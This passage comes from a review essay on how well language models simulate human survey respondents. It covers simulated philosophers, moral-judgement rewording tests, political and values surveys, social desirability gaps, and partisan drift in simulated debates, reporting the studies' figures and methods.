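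Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every simulated philosopher on ten questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on seven. Llama's seven include Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability, and the question of whether a statue and the lump of clay it consists of are one thing or two. Neither question seems to have a socially approved answer, so models evidently converge even without one.

When the simulated philosophers differed, they often differed by stereotype, and some of these stereotypes are accurate. In the full PhilPapers Survey of 1,785 philosophers, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accept theism, 61 percentage points more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced a strong link between this specialty and theism. But its strongest link, a correlation of 0.93, was between specialising in the philosophy of biology and accepting the "biological view" of personal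 identity, which holds that a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. The full survey found no significant link between the two. Nothing connects them except the word "biology", and Shi and Haupt conclude that the models rely on such verbal associations.

The exaggeration is concentrated in a few pairs like this, where the label suggested an answer and simulated philosophers followed their backgrounds extremely closely. Across about 9,000 pairs of background facts and opinions, the average strength of the correlation was slightly lower in the models (0.077 to 0.091) than among the 277 people (0.099), although small samples push the human average up.

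Shi and Haupt also report that the models' answers to different questions are too strongly correlated. They used principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions that account for the most variation between respondents. The top six dimensions accounted for 22% of the variance in people's answers and 28% to 34% in the models'. The main human dimension combined questions from logic, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind, while GPT-4o's was mostly about consciousness. If a model answers by matching words, its answers to questions on the same topic will rise and fall together, which would produce the excess correlation.

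The human data in this comparison are weak because the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions. If they skipped questions independently, only about ten of the 277 would have answered both questions in a typical pair, and a correlation based on ten people is mostly noise. That noise would spread the variance over many dimensions and make the human opinions look less structured than they are.

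Better evidence for excessive correlation comes from surveys of the general public. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports that opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated Americans as among real ones. Two samples of real people differed by at most 8% on the same measure. The newest model tested, GPT-6.1-Sol, had the highest ratio, but it answered all the questions in one call, which could have made its answers more consistent. Suchecki and Florès found something similar in Europe, where simulated answers to 15 questions spanned about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for human answers.

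Shi and Haupt then tried preference training as a remedy, using DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 pairs of answers built from the replies of 226 philosophers. In each pair, the philosopher's actual position was the preferred answer and its opposite was the rejected one. By one measure, the pattern of correlations between questions moved 60% closer to the human pattern. But the variance fell by a third, from 0.042 to 0.028, and the number of questions on which all simulated respondents gave the same answer rose from seven to 15. Answers became more varied on environmental ethics and less varied on abortion.

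So preference training can reduce variety even when the preferred answers come from people who disagree with one another. This may be because the training data, taken from the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, lacked explicit biographical details. The model could learn which answer was usually preferred, but not which kind of philosopher gives it. Shi and Haupt themselves suggest three possible causes: overfitting, too few examples, and a training objective that favours a single "correct" position over a range of positions. Results from one small model aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

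### Scenarios reworded to mean something else

If models answer by verbal association, changing a few words should affect their answers less than people's, even when the change reverses the meaning. Schröder and colleagues tested this with moral judgements. Earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 short moral scenarios, and had taken this as a sign that models could replace participants. Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 of these scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. According to Dataconomy, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded versions on a scale that started at −4 for the most unethical behaviour.

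| Scenario (original → reworded) | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour → on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to get information → taking his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

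In the first three rows, rewording the scenario changed people's ratings but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's. The model condemned shutting out a mosquito almost as harshly as shutting out a neighbour. Overall, Cummins describes the model's ratings of the original and reworded versions as nearly identical. In the last row, however, the model's ratings changed slightly more than people's did. That rewording removed the violent verb, whereas the others kept the words that signal cruelty or virtue. The model may also have read "shave" as a typing error for "shame", but a typing error would not explain its response to the mosquito scenario.

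The test shows that agreement with human averages on well-known scenarios is poor evidence that a model will judge a new one as people would. The model's answers also varied much less than people's. On the debt scenario, the standard deviation of people's answers rose from 1.46 to 2.34 after the rewording, because some saw hungry children and others still saw a responsible payer, while the model's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. So the wording led the model to apply a norm about paying one's debts in a case where many people think it no longer holds.

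### Inaction and the answer "no"

A fixed habit of answering can also make simulated respondents agree, regardless of a question's subject. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found two such habits in the four experiments reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They asked models both to advise people and to answer as a research participant would.

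In the first experiment, 285 people from a representative American sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 problems. Nine of these set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models chose the altruistic option, which is the approved answer by almost any standard, more often than people did. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or to report wrongdoing at work. On these, the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing, even when acting might help more people.

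Approval does not explain this second result well. Many people admire whistleblowers, and *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule. People also tend to favour inaction, which psychologists call omission bias, but the bias was stronger in the models.

The first experiment could not separate a preference for inaction from a preference for answering "no", because refusing to act often meant answering "no". For the second, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas so that the same decision required a "yes" in one version and a "no" in another. For example, someone who answers "no" to "Should we legalise this?" should answer "yes" to "Should we keep it illegal?". People were fairly consistent across versions. The models tended to answer "no" in both,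 and they still favoured inaction after the researchers accounted for this. In an earlier abstract of the work, Cheung and colleagues name GPT-4o as an exception to the tendency to answer "no".

A leaning towards "no" is a bigger problem for a simulated survey than a leaning towards inaction. A pollster who asked only whether to legalise a practice would find near-unanimous opposition to legalisation, and one who asked only whether to ban it would find near-unanimous opposition to the ban. Both samples would have converged without expressing an opinion on the practice. A leaning towards inaction persists when the question is reworded, but it is easy to mistake for a moral principle. For instance, GPT-3.5's unanimous refusal to push a man in front of a trolley is compatible with either a norm against killing or a general reluctance to act.

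The third experiment used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Both leanings appeared again in the models but not in the human participants, so artificial dilemmas did not cause them. In the fourth experiment, the leanings appeared in the chat version of Llama 3.1 but not in its base model.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' moral choices, and they argue that earlier conclusions about those choices do not hold up. The Singapore questions all used a scale from never justifiable to always justifiable. If the scale were reversed, simulated respondents would surely still condemn terrorism, but the narrow cluster of answers around 5.4 on the death penalty might well move.

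## Political surveys: how much disagreement the simulations keep

Political surveys are in one way easier to simulate than the trolley question, because the persona can include the person's party, which predicts a great deal about their answers.

*Out of One, Many*, published in 2023, introduced silicon sampling. Argyle and colleagues wrote short first-person backstories for participants in the American National Election Studies and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about whom each person had voted for. The backstories gave the person's race, sex, age and state, as well as their party and ideology. The review *AI-generated survey data* reports a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and real votes across three presidential elections.

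These are tetrachoric correlations, which treat each either-or answer as the visible side of a continuous leaning and estimate how closely the leanings are related. If the real and simulated electorates both split evenly, a tetrachoric correlation of $\rho$ corresponds to a match rate of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

so the simulated vote would match the real one for about 86% to 89% of people.

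That is a good result, but the question is unusually easy. Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate about nine times in ten, so predicting their votes from the party in the backstory alone would work about as well. Nearly all the disagreement over the vote is between the parties, so a simulation has little disagreement within each party to lose. A policy question on which a third of each party disagrees with the party's majority would be a harder test.

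Argyle and colleagues also checked whether the simulation preserved the links between people's characteristics and their opinions. The simulated and human values of Cramér's V, the measure used for Singapore, differed by only 0.026 on average. GPT-5.4's simulated Singaporeans were much further off, but the two studies asked about different things, and Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, a base model. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on 52 attitude questions. They did not find that the models reproduced the structure of people's opinions as faithfully as Argyle and colleagues had reported.

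Also in 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They asked nine models 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the probabilities the models gave each answer option with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. The mismatch with the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models tuned on human feedback often put nearly all the probability on one option. They gave Joe Biden's performance as president more than 99% approval, for example, while the public was divided. Telling models to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

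An approval rate of 99% shows both a political lean and a loss of variety, since even a sample made up entirely of real Democrats would have contained more dissent. The lean was part of a broader tendency for the tuned models to come closest to the views of wealthier, educated and liberal Americans, according to Wang's summary of the study.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models questions from a US Census Bureau survey. After the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options, the models chose each option about equally often. A model that splits its answers evenly will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided, regardless of what that group believes. This weakens rankings of which groups a model resembles, but it does not explain a result such as 99% approval of a president.

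### Pew's digital twins

The Pew Research Center later ran its own test using digital twins, simulated respondents that each stand in for one particular person and receive a profile of that person. Smith and five colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that it can't really. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

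In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, Smith (2026) faults the twins for tending to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and for portraying some answers as nearly universal.

Both faults can hardly occur on the same question. If a sample has two groups of equal size and 98% of respondents overall give the same answer, the groups can differ by at most four percentage points, with 100% giving that answer in one and 96% in the other. The twins must therefore have divided along group lines on some questions and agreed across groups on others.

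The larger errors for Republicans could come from either a liberal default or a caricature of conservatives. If 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, a simulation with 95% support in both parties is off by 15 points for Democrats and 55 for Republicans. A simulation with 95% support among Democrats and 10% among Republicans is off by 15 and 30 points. The error is larger for Republicans in both cases, although the first simulation erased the gap between the parties and the second more than doubled it. To tell the two faults apart, a researcher has to check whether simulated Republicans are too close to Democrats, as under a liberal default, or too far from them, as under a caricature.

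The errors for Black adults are harder to explain by a liberal default alone. Most Black Americans vote Democratic, so a simulation that gave everyone the typical Democratic answer should not be especially inaccurate for them. It could be if it ignored how Black Democrats differ from other Democrats, or replaced those differences with a stereotype. In a May 2026 Q&A, Pew Research Center had already warned that AI estimates stereotype groups, understate disagreement, and represent Republicans less well than Democrats.

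Pew also examined how the twins express certainty and factual knowledge. A real sample includes people who are unsure or don't know the facts, and a simulation that gives everyone a firm, informed view leaves them out, regardless of any political lean. The results varied by AI model, so an answer that is nearly universal in one silicon sample may not be in another.

### Countries without individuals

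Pew's twins had detailed profiles. Wang used the European Social Survey to test whether more detail about a person brings the simulation closer to that person. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42 questions as 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. The full profile had 20 facts, including education, income, position on the left-right scale and party affiliation. Wang added and removed blocks of these facts to see which ones mattered. The experiment generated 34.6 million answers in total.

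Only the country made a consistent difference. Adding its name to a profile of three demographic facts produced the jump in correlation described earlier, and Wang's richer profiles brought no consistent further gain. The resulting correlation of 0.52 is still modest, since on a typical question the simulated averages account for about 27% of the variation between the real country averages. A method with no language model, which estimates each country from the average of its neighbours, came closer to the true levels than every version of the simulation and ranked the countries about as well.

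Within countries, the simulated answers had almost no relation to those of the matching people, whether the prompt told the model to be the person or to predict what the person would say. The sample was large enough to detect even a weak relation. Wang had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.11 for one question in one country, and as small as 0.02 in the pooled data.

A simulation can get a country's average roughly right even if it can't predict individuals' answers, because errors about individuals cancel out. The average might also match because the country's name prompts the model to repeat what others say about its people rather than what they think, and the match alone can't rule this out. Wang points to research on beliefs about national character, in which raters agree about what a nation is like but their ratings differ from its people's actual traits. A model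 that had learned such beliefs would give consistent answers for every Italian persona, and those answers might all be wrong in the same way.

The study probably understates what a political persona can do. The profiles described party affiliation in general terms without naming a party, which Wang acknowledges may have weakened the match with individuals. Both models are also small by current standards. When Suchecki and Florès used larger models and richer profiles on the same survey, the answers followed the profile too closely instead of ignoring it, which didn't bring the simulation any closer to the person.

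Part of the cross-country pattern came from the answer format. Most questions gave the scale as bare numbers, and when a low number meant more of something, the model tended to rank the countries backwards. Labeling the ends of the scale in words stopped this. Without the labels, a reader could have mistaken the model's misreading of the scale for a surprising finding about European opinion. Two of these reversed questions were no use for the main comparison because the model gave nearly the same answer for every respondent in all 30 countries.

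Wang cites a 2025 study by Boelaert and colleagues that also found that the persona had little effect. Models told to answer as different social groups gave nearly the same spread of answers for each group.

### Gender, politics and religion

How much the persona matters also depends on the topic. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, took 16 questions about gender, politics and religion from the World Values Survey and simulated 100 of its respondents with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. They compared three methods. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it reasoned step by step before answering. The third, which they call ClaimSim, was an attempt to force variety into the answers, and it worked as follows:

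1. For each attribute of the person, such as being male or having little education, the model generated five claims about the question.
2. It summarised the claims and pointed out where they agreed and where they conflicted.
3. It read the summaries for all the attributes and then chose an answer as the person.

The first step tests whether a model can produce more than one view. On half of the questions, the claims took the same side regardless of the attribute. The models produced varied claims on all the religion questions, 60% of the gender questions and 15% of the politics questions. With only 16 questions, these shares would fit four out of four for religion, three out of five for gender and one out of seven for politics, so the ranking of topics is based on very few questions.

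The views that never varied are a mixed group. The models always produced claims in favour of the government having the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas, and they always agreed that being a housewife is as fulfilling as working for pay. The second answer is inoffensive, but support for surveillance is hard to call the socially approved position, at least among the educated liberals whom tuned models are supposed to resemble.

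In a third case, the model's answer looks more like the effect of a social norm. One real respondent, a man born in the 1970s with a mid-level education, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. When GPT-4o-mini or one of the other models reasoned before answering for him, it chose "strongly disagree" and explained that he valued education equally for both, despite the norms of the past. With ClaimSim, the claim for his sex favoured boys and the claim for his education favoured equality. The model then chose "disagree", which was milder but still contradicted his real answer.

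Yu and colleagues found that this was typical. ClaimSim mostly moved answers between neighbouring options, such as from "strongly disagree" to "disagree". It spread the answers out more, but often in ways that didn't match the real answers. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real answers, which reflects how many answers would have to move along the scale to match, and how far. Lower is better. Each cell gives the distance with step-by-step reasoning, then with ClaimSim.

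| Model | Gender | Politics | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.59 → 0.96 | 0.68 → 0.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.28 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.53 | 0.45 → 0.40 |
| Llama 4 | 0.65 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.62 |

ClaimSim did better in five of the nine cells. On politics, where the models produced the least variety, it made two of the three models worse. Accuracy for individuals did not improve much either. On the gender questions, GPT-4o-mini chose the person's exact answer 40% of the time when it answered directly and 30% with ClaimSim. Yu and colleagues describe all three methods as only slightly better than guessing. They attribute the fixed viewpoints to RLHF but did not test a base model, so they can't establish that from their results.

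### When the camps separate and when they merge

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far of whether simulated groups end up too far apart or too close together. It checked three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven topics from health and crime to politics and values. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differ most. Results also varied by model, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different directions on the same question.

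On specific questions, the models erased group differences in people's reports of their own lives, such as their access to services. They exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. Across all questions, they were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

The models' answers for groups were also less accurate than a simulation that ignored groups and gave each of them the survey's average answer. This is a low bar, but a model can miss it by exaggerating the differences between groups. Suppose a group is 5 points above the average. Giving it the average answer is an error of 5 points. A simulation that has the average right but puts the group 12 points above it is off by 7, even though the group leans in the right direction. A simulation with the right average is less accurate than the no-groups baseline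 if it more than doubles a group's distance from that average or puts the group on the wrong side of it. A simulation with the wrong average can be less accurate even if the gaps between its groups are exactly right.

Simulations can understate the differences between parties. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that in tests, a system called THESEUS pulled every party toward an even split. Its error averaged 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the sample as a whole. Verasight is a survey company, so it has an interest in the outcome, but a company that wanted to discredit digital twins would have no reason to report this error rather than exaggerated party differences.

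An error of this kind adds disagreement within a party. If 90% of Democrats hold a view and the simulation gives 76%, the variance among simulated Democrats is 0.18, twice the real 0.09. If the simulation also raises Republican support from 10% to 22%, the gap between the parties shrinks from 80 points to 54. Much of the error disappears in the overall figure because the two parties' errors offset each other. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

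Most of these results fit one explanation, which is that the camps separate when the persona contains a label that people often connect with the question in writing. Party is such a label for the vote, and country is one for national averages. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the personas included religion, and the religion questions were the ones on which the models always gave more than one view. The personas also included attributes such as sex, birth decade and education, which are weak predictors of whether someone favours video surveillance, and on that question the models gave the same answer for everybody. The explanation also fits the erased differences in access to services. Poorer people may well have more trouble seeing a doctor, but that is a fact about their lives and not a position people argue about in public, as they do with party positions. THESEUS is the exception, since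 its personas drifted to the middle even on politics.

On this account, a model's "correct answer" to a question can depend on whom it is simulating. It may have one answer for Democrats and another for Republicans, with simulated members of each party agreeing with each other more than real members do. Pooling the two parties would hide this missing disagreement, as in the earlier two-group example, so a researcher has to compare simulated and real people of the same party.

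This also limits how much social approval can explain. It might explain why every persona gives the same answer, such as support for equal education for boys and girls. But if simulated Republicans oppose a climate policy more uniformly than real Republicans, and simulated Democrats support it more uniformly than real Democrats, at least one simulated group has moved away from whichever answer is socially approved.

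## Which answer they converge on: loaded questions and simulated debates

When nearly all simulated respondents agree, their shared answer could be the socially approved one, the left-leaning one, the one most people give, a safe middle option or the one that fits the facts. These often coincide. For example, most Americans would probably say that university matters as much for girls as for boys, and that answer is also socially approved and left-leaning, so near-unanimity on it is poor evidence for any single explanation. We can only tell the explanations apart by using questions where these answers differ.

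### Diversity, housework and same-sex marriage

Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, put ten social and political questions to 5,441 simulated Americans. They drew each persona's eight attributes at random from the make-up of the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES) sample, and GPT-3.5 answered as that persona. On six of the ten questions, the answers were concentrated on one option. For example, 90% of simulated respondents said growing racial and ethnic diversity makes the United States a better place to live, compared with about 55% of human respondents. When asked whether a family is better or worse off if the man works and the woman looks after the home, 96% of simulated respondents chose "makes no difference".

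Sun and colleagues explain both results as a bias toward harmless answers, which they trace to OpenAI's training. But the two answers have little in common beyond being inoffensive, since "better" takes a side, unlike "makes no difference". Both are the most common answers among real respondents, so a model that simply exaggerated the majority view would have given them too.

The answers on same-sex marriage don't fit the rule that the model exaggerates majorities. Among real respondents, 70% of white people and 57% of Black people were in favour, compared with 77% and 96% in the simulation. GPT-3.5 raised the smaller majority more, reversing the order of the two groups, whereas a model that exaggerated majorities should have raised the larger one more. The personas are a likely reason. The simulated Black sample had the real group's mix of attributes, so most of its members were presumably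 Democrats, and the model seems to have given them the typical Democratic answer. Pew's digital twins of Black adults may have been inaccurate for the same reason.

Across the ten questions, Sun and colleagues found about twice as much error for Democrats (0.55) as for Republicans (0.26), and the most for Black respondents (0.63). A model that simply defaulted to liberal answers should instead be least accurate for Republicans. The error measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, heavily penalises a simulation for leaving out answers that people gave, so simulated Democrats who agree almost unanimously score badly even when they give the answer that most real Democrats give.

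### The desirability gap

Chapala and colleagues repeated this design with three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini. Five annotators, including three of the study's authors, picked the most approved option for each of the ten questions by American norms rather than their own views. They agreed on seven questions at first and on nine after discussion. The tenth, about the state of the economy, has no approved answer. The annotators fixed their labels before anyone looked at the models' answers.

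The signed desirability gap compares how far the simulated and human samples lean toward the approved answer:

$$D = \frac{S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{human}}}{Z}, \qquad S = \sum_o w_o\, p_o$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of the sample choosing option $o$. On most of the questions, the weight $w_o$ is 1 for the approved option and 0 for the others, and $Z$ is 1. The gap $D$ is then the difference between the shares of simulated respondents and people who choose the approved option. If 98% of simulated respondents and 55% of people choose "better", $D$ is 0.43. On rating scales, the weight is the option's position on the scale and $Z$ is the length of the scale.

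The average gap was positive for every model, at 0.22 for Llama 8B, 0.12 for Llama 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. Some gaps were negative and partly offset the positive ones, so the average absolute gaps were larger, at 0.31, 0.18 and 0.20 respectively.

The table shows the gaps for two of the models. The liberal and conservative columns give the share of real respondents who chose the approved answer or, for climate change, their average position on the scale.

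| Question | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap, GPT-4.1-mini | Gap, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial diversity | 0.82 | 0.38 | +0.43 | +0.35 |
| Drug addiction | 0.79 | 0.62 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Admitting refugees | 0.83 | 0.36 | +0.29 | +0.42 |
| Income inequality | 0.78 | 0.18 | +0.22 | +0.40 |
| Health insurance | 0.83 | 0.27 | +0.20 | +0.42 |
| Same-sex marriage | 0.92 | 0.46 | +0.15 | +0.29 |
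| Climate change | 0.88 | 0.39 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Gun regulation | 0.82 | 0.24 | +0.05 | −0.33 |
| Gender roles | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.05 | +0.24 |

The persona substantially affected the answers, mainly through its politics. Measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common, GPT-4.1-mini's average distance from the human answers was 0.090 with the full persona, 0.186 when the persona omitted ideology and party, and 0.265 with no persona. So the models leaned toward approved answers even though the persona's politics affected their answers.

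### Approval or politics

The approved answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so Chapala and colleagues treat the gaps on the most divisive questions as reflecting both approval and politics. They consider the questions on drug addiction and gender roles cleaner tests of the effect of approval, because these divide liberals from conservatives much less.

A political lean doesn't fully explain the gaps between the models' answers and people's, because the largest gaps aren't on the most divisive questions. On gun regulation, the second most divisive question, GPT-4.1-mini was close to the human answers and Llama 8B chose the approved answer much less often than people did. Drug addiction divides the camps far less, yet both models had a gap of 0.30 on it.

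That gap isn't clear evidence of a pull toward the approved answer either. Most conservatives also chose the approved answer on drug addiction. About 70% of the whole human sample did, so a gap of 0.30 means practically every simulated respondent gave the majority answer.

On gender roles, the approved answer differs from both the majority answer and the middle one. When asked about an arrangement where the man works and the woman stays at home, the approved answer, according to the annotators, is that it is worse for the family. Only 8% of liberals and 3% of conservatives chose this answer, while most people chose the neutral option. More than a quarter of Llama 8B's simulated respondents chose "worse", which neither an exaggerated majority nor a preference for the middle can explain. But GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever chose it, and Llama 70B's gap was only 0.05. The annotators' label is also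 open to doubt, because an answer that so few Americans give may not be one that other Americans approve of.

Llama 70B erred in the other direction on same-sex marriage. About 70% of people were in favour, but support among the model's simulated respondents was 17 points lower. Support is the approved, left-leaning and majority answer, so a tendency to favour any of those three kinds of answer doesn't explain the result.

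Chapala and colleagues put ten World Values Survey questions to GPT-4.1-mini with Dutch, German and British personas. On the question about strong leaders, the gap between simulated and real answers was 0.25 to 0.34, while real left-wing and right-wing respondents differed by only 0.11 to 0.19. A political lean is not enough to explain the gap, because even a sample made up entirely of real left-wingers would not have been as close to the approved end as the simulated one. The model could have favored the approved answer. It could also have exaggerated the majority view, since real right-wing respondents leaned toward the approved end too.

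On government surveillance, the simulated respondents leaned away from the approved answer in all three countries, by 0.18 to 0.31. Real left-wingers were closer to the approved end on this question too, so a left-leaning default would have moved the simulated answers towards that end. Surveillance was also unusual in Yu and colleagues' study, where the models always produced arguments in favour of it.

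The labels describe what a whole country approves of, but a conservative who opposes admitting more refugees may be giving the answer that friends and family approve of. If a model gives a conservative persona the national norm instead, its answer doesn't reflect the approval that matters to that person. A population whose majority leans the other way would be a good test, which Chapala and colleagues list as future work.

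### Personality tests, where politics matters less

Personality questionnaires largely avoid the political confound. People generally prefer to appear outgoing, conscientious and calm whatever their politics, and there is no majority opinion to repeat about whether someone worries a lot. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a standard 100-item test of five traits without assigning personas, so the results describe the models' default answers.

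The researchers varied how many questions they put in one prompt. With one question at a time, GPT-4's average scores ranged from 2.87 to 3.64 on a scale from 1 to 5. With 20 at a time, extraversion rose from 3.00 to 3.74 and conscientiousness from 3.25 to 4.20, while neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift toward the desirable end was very large, at 1.20 human standard deviations.

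Models recognise a personality test more easily when they see more of its questions. After five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the test with over 90% accuracy. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect on its scores as asking five questions at once. The same model gave answers near the middle in one setting and socially approved answers in another.

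When Salecha and colleagues reversed every item, so that agreeing meant having less of the trait, GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54. A tendency to agree with statements may explain some of that drop, but it can't explain the shift that remained. The shift between one question per prompt and ten also varied by model. It was 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2, 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.98 for Llama 3.

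These results suggest that putting a whole questionnaire in one prompt should produce approved answers more often than asking each question separately. In Lam and colleagues' survey of simulated Singaporeans, however, the average error on moral questions was nearly the same either way. This may be because what is at stake in a moral question is already clear when it is asked alone.

### What happens when the question changes

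Survey researchers have long reduced social desirability bias by asking people what somebody else would think. Chapala and colleagues tried this and three other remedies on their simulated respondents.

The main remedy replaced "do you think" with a question about "this respondent". On four of the ten questions, it also made the wording more neutral or changed the answer options. The average absolute gap fell by 0.065 for Llama 8B and 0.050 for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose by 0.043 for Llama 70B. Most of the benefit seems to come from the third person. When the researchers changed only that, the results were as follows:

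| Model | Absolute gap before | Change | 95% interval across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.314 | −0.064 | −0.122 to −0.006 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.198 | −0.043 | −0.082 to −0.004 |
| Llama 70B | 0.178 | +0.029 | −0.089 to +0.148 |

Judging by the intervals, the effect on the two models that improved probably holds beyond these nine questions. For Llama 8B, the whole distribution of answers also moved reliably closer to the human one. Chapala and colleagues caution that most of the other average effects in their study did not generalise.

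Reverse-coding was less successful. It meant asking, for example, whether climate change is unrelated to severe weather instead of how much it affects the weather. The researchers judged it feasible for only six questions, and on average it increased both the gap and the distance from human answers in all three models. Much of the increase came from the question on gender roles, whose reversed version described a couple who share paid work and housework. That isn't really the opposite of the original, so the increase may reflect a changed meaning more than a failure of reverse-coding.

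Appeals to sincerity backfired for GPT-4.1-mini. When Chapala and colleagues told the model that there were no correct or desirable answers, that nobody would judge it and that it should answer honestly, its average absolute gap rose from 0.198 to 0.263. Asking for logical, objective answers also increased the gap, by 0.042. Both effects held across questions. The researchers suggest that such instructions may highlight that someone is evaluating the answers, but they did not test this. The Llama models showed no reliable effect.

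Third-person wording had fairly stable effects on the same questions in the 2020 and 2024 ANES. In Europe, the questions about strong leaders and about the environment versus the economy were the only two where it both narrowed a positive gap and brought the answers closer to human ones in all three countries.

The success of third-person wording doesn't show whether approval or politics causes the gap, because a model giving its own left-leaning opinion might also move closer to the human answers when asked to predict somebody else's. A smaller gap also doesn't always mean a more accurate simulation. With the full rewording, GPT-4.1-mini's gap on income inequality narrowed by 0.043, but its distance from the human answers grew by 0.047.

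### Partisans who drift toward the default

In a simulated debate, the model has to maintain a persona's opinion while reading arguments against it. Researchers can then see which opinions the model moves toward when it stops following the persona.

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) generated 40 Republican and 40 Democratic life stories and had GPT-3.5 argue as these people about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They gave a third participant only the instruction "You are an American" and used its answers to measure the model's default view. Before the debate and after each round, every participant rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the ratings out of the conversation so that participants could not react to them. They ran each debate 40 times with different personas.

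The default participant's views hardly changed during the debates, while the partisans' views drifted toward them. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the default participant was closer to the Democrat, and the Republican came to disagree much less. On illegal immigration, the default participant leaned toward neither side, and the two partisans met near the middle. The partisans still drifted when the researchers removed the default participant, so the drift wasn't simply a response to an extra opponent.

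Two simulated Republicans talking to each other also became more moderate and moved toward the default, as did two simulated Democrats. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in England in which discussions among supporters of the same party made their views more polarised. Exposure to opposing arguments can't explain why the simulated allies became more moderate, because neither of them holds the opposing view.

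To test whether the default caused the drift, the researchers changed it. They asked a simulated Republican 100 broad political questions, collected 20 answers to each and trained the small model Mistral 7B on those 2,000 answers. They then repeated the debates with the original personas. All three participants now saw climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect. After the Republican training, the default participant's final rating for racism fell from 8.4 to between 1.9 and 5.1, depending on how much of the model the training could change.

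This is strong evidence that the endpoint depends on the model's own leaning and isn't fixed by the topic. It is weaker evidence about the drift itself. All three participants run on the same model, so training that model to sound more Republican also changes how it plays a Democrat before the debate begins.

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, found a similar pattern in more models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek R1. Their debates lasted ten rounds, and a separate model, rather than the participants themselves, scored each statement from 1 to 7. The neutral participant was usually closer to the Democrat, and Republicans moved toward the neutral participant even though their instructions were to persuade it. When the participants ran on different models, the neutral one didn't favour the partisan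 that shared its model.

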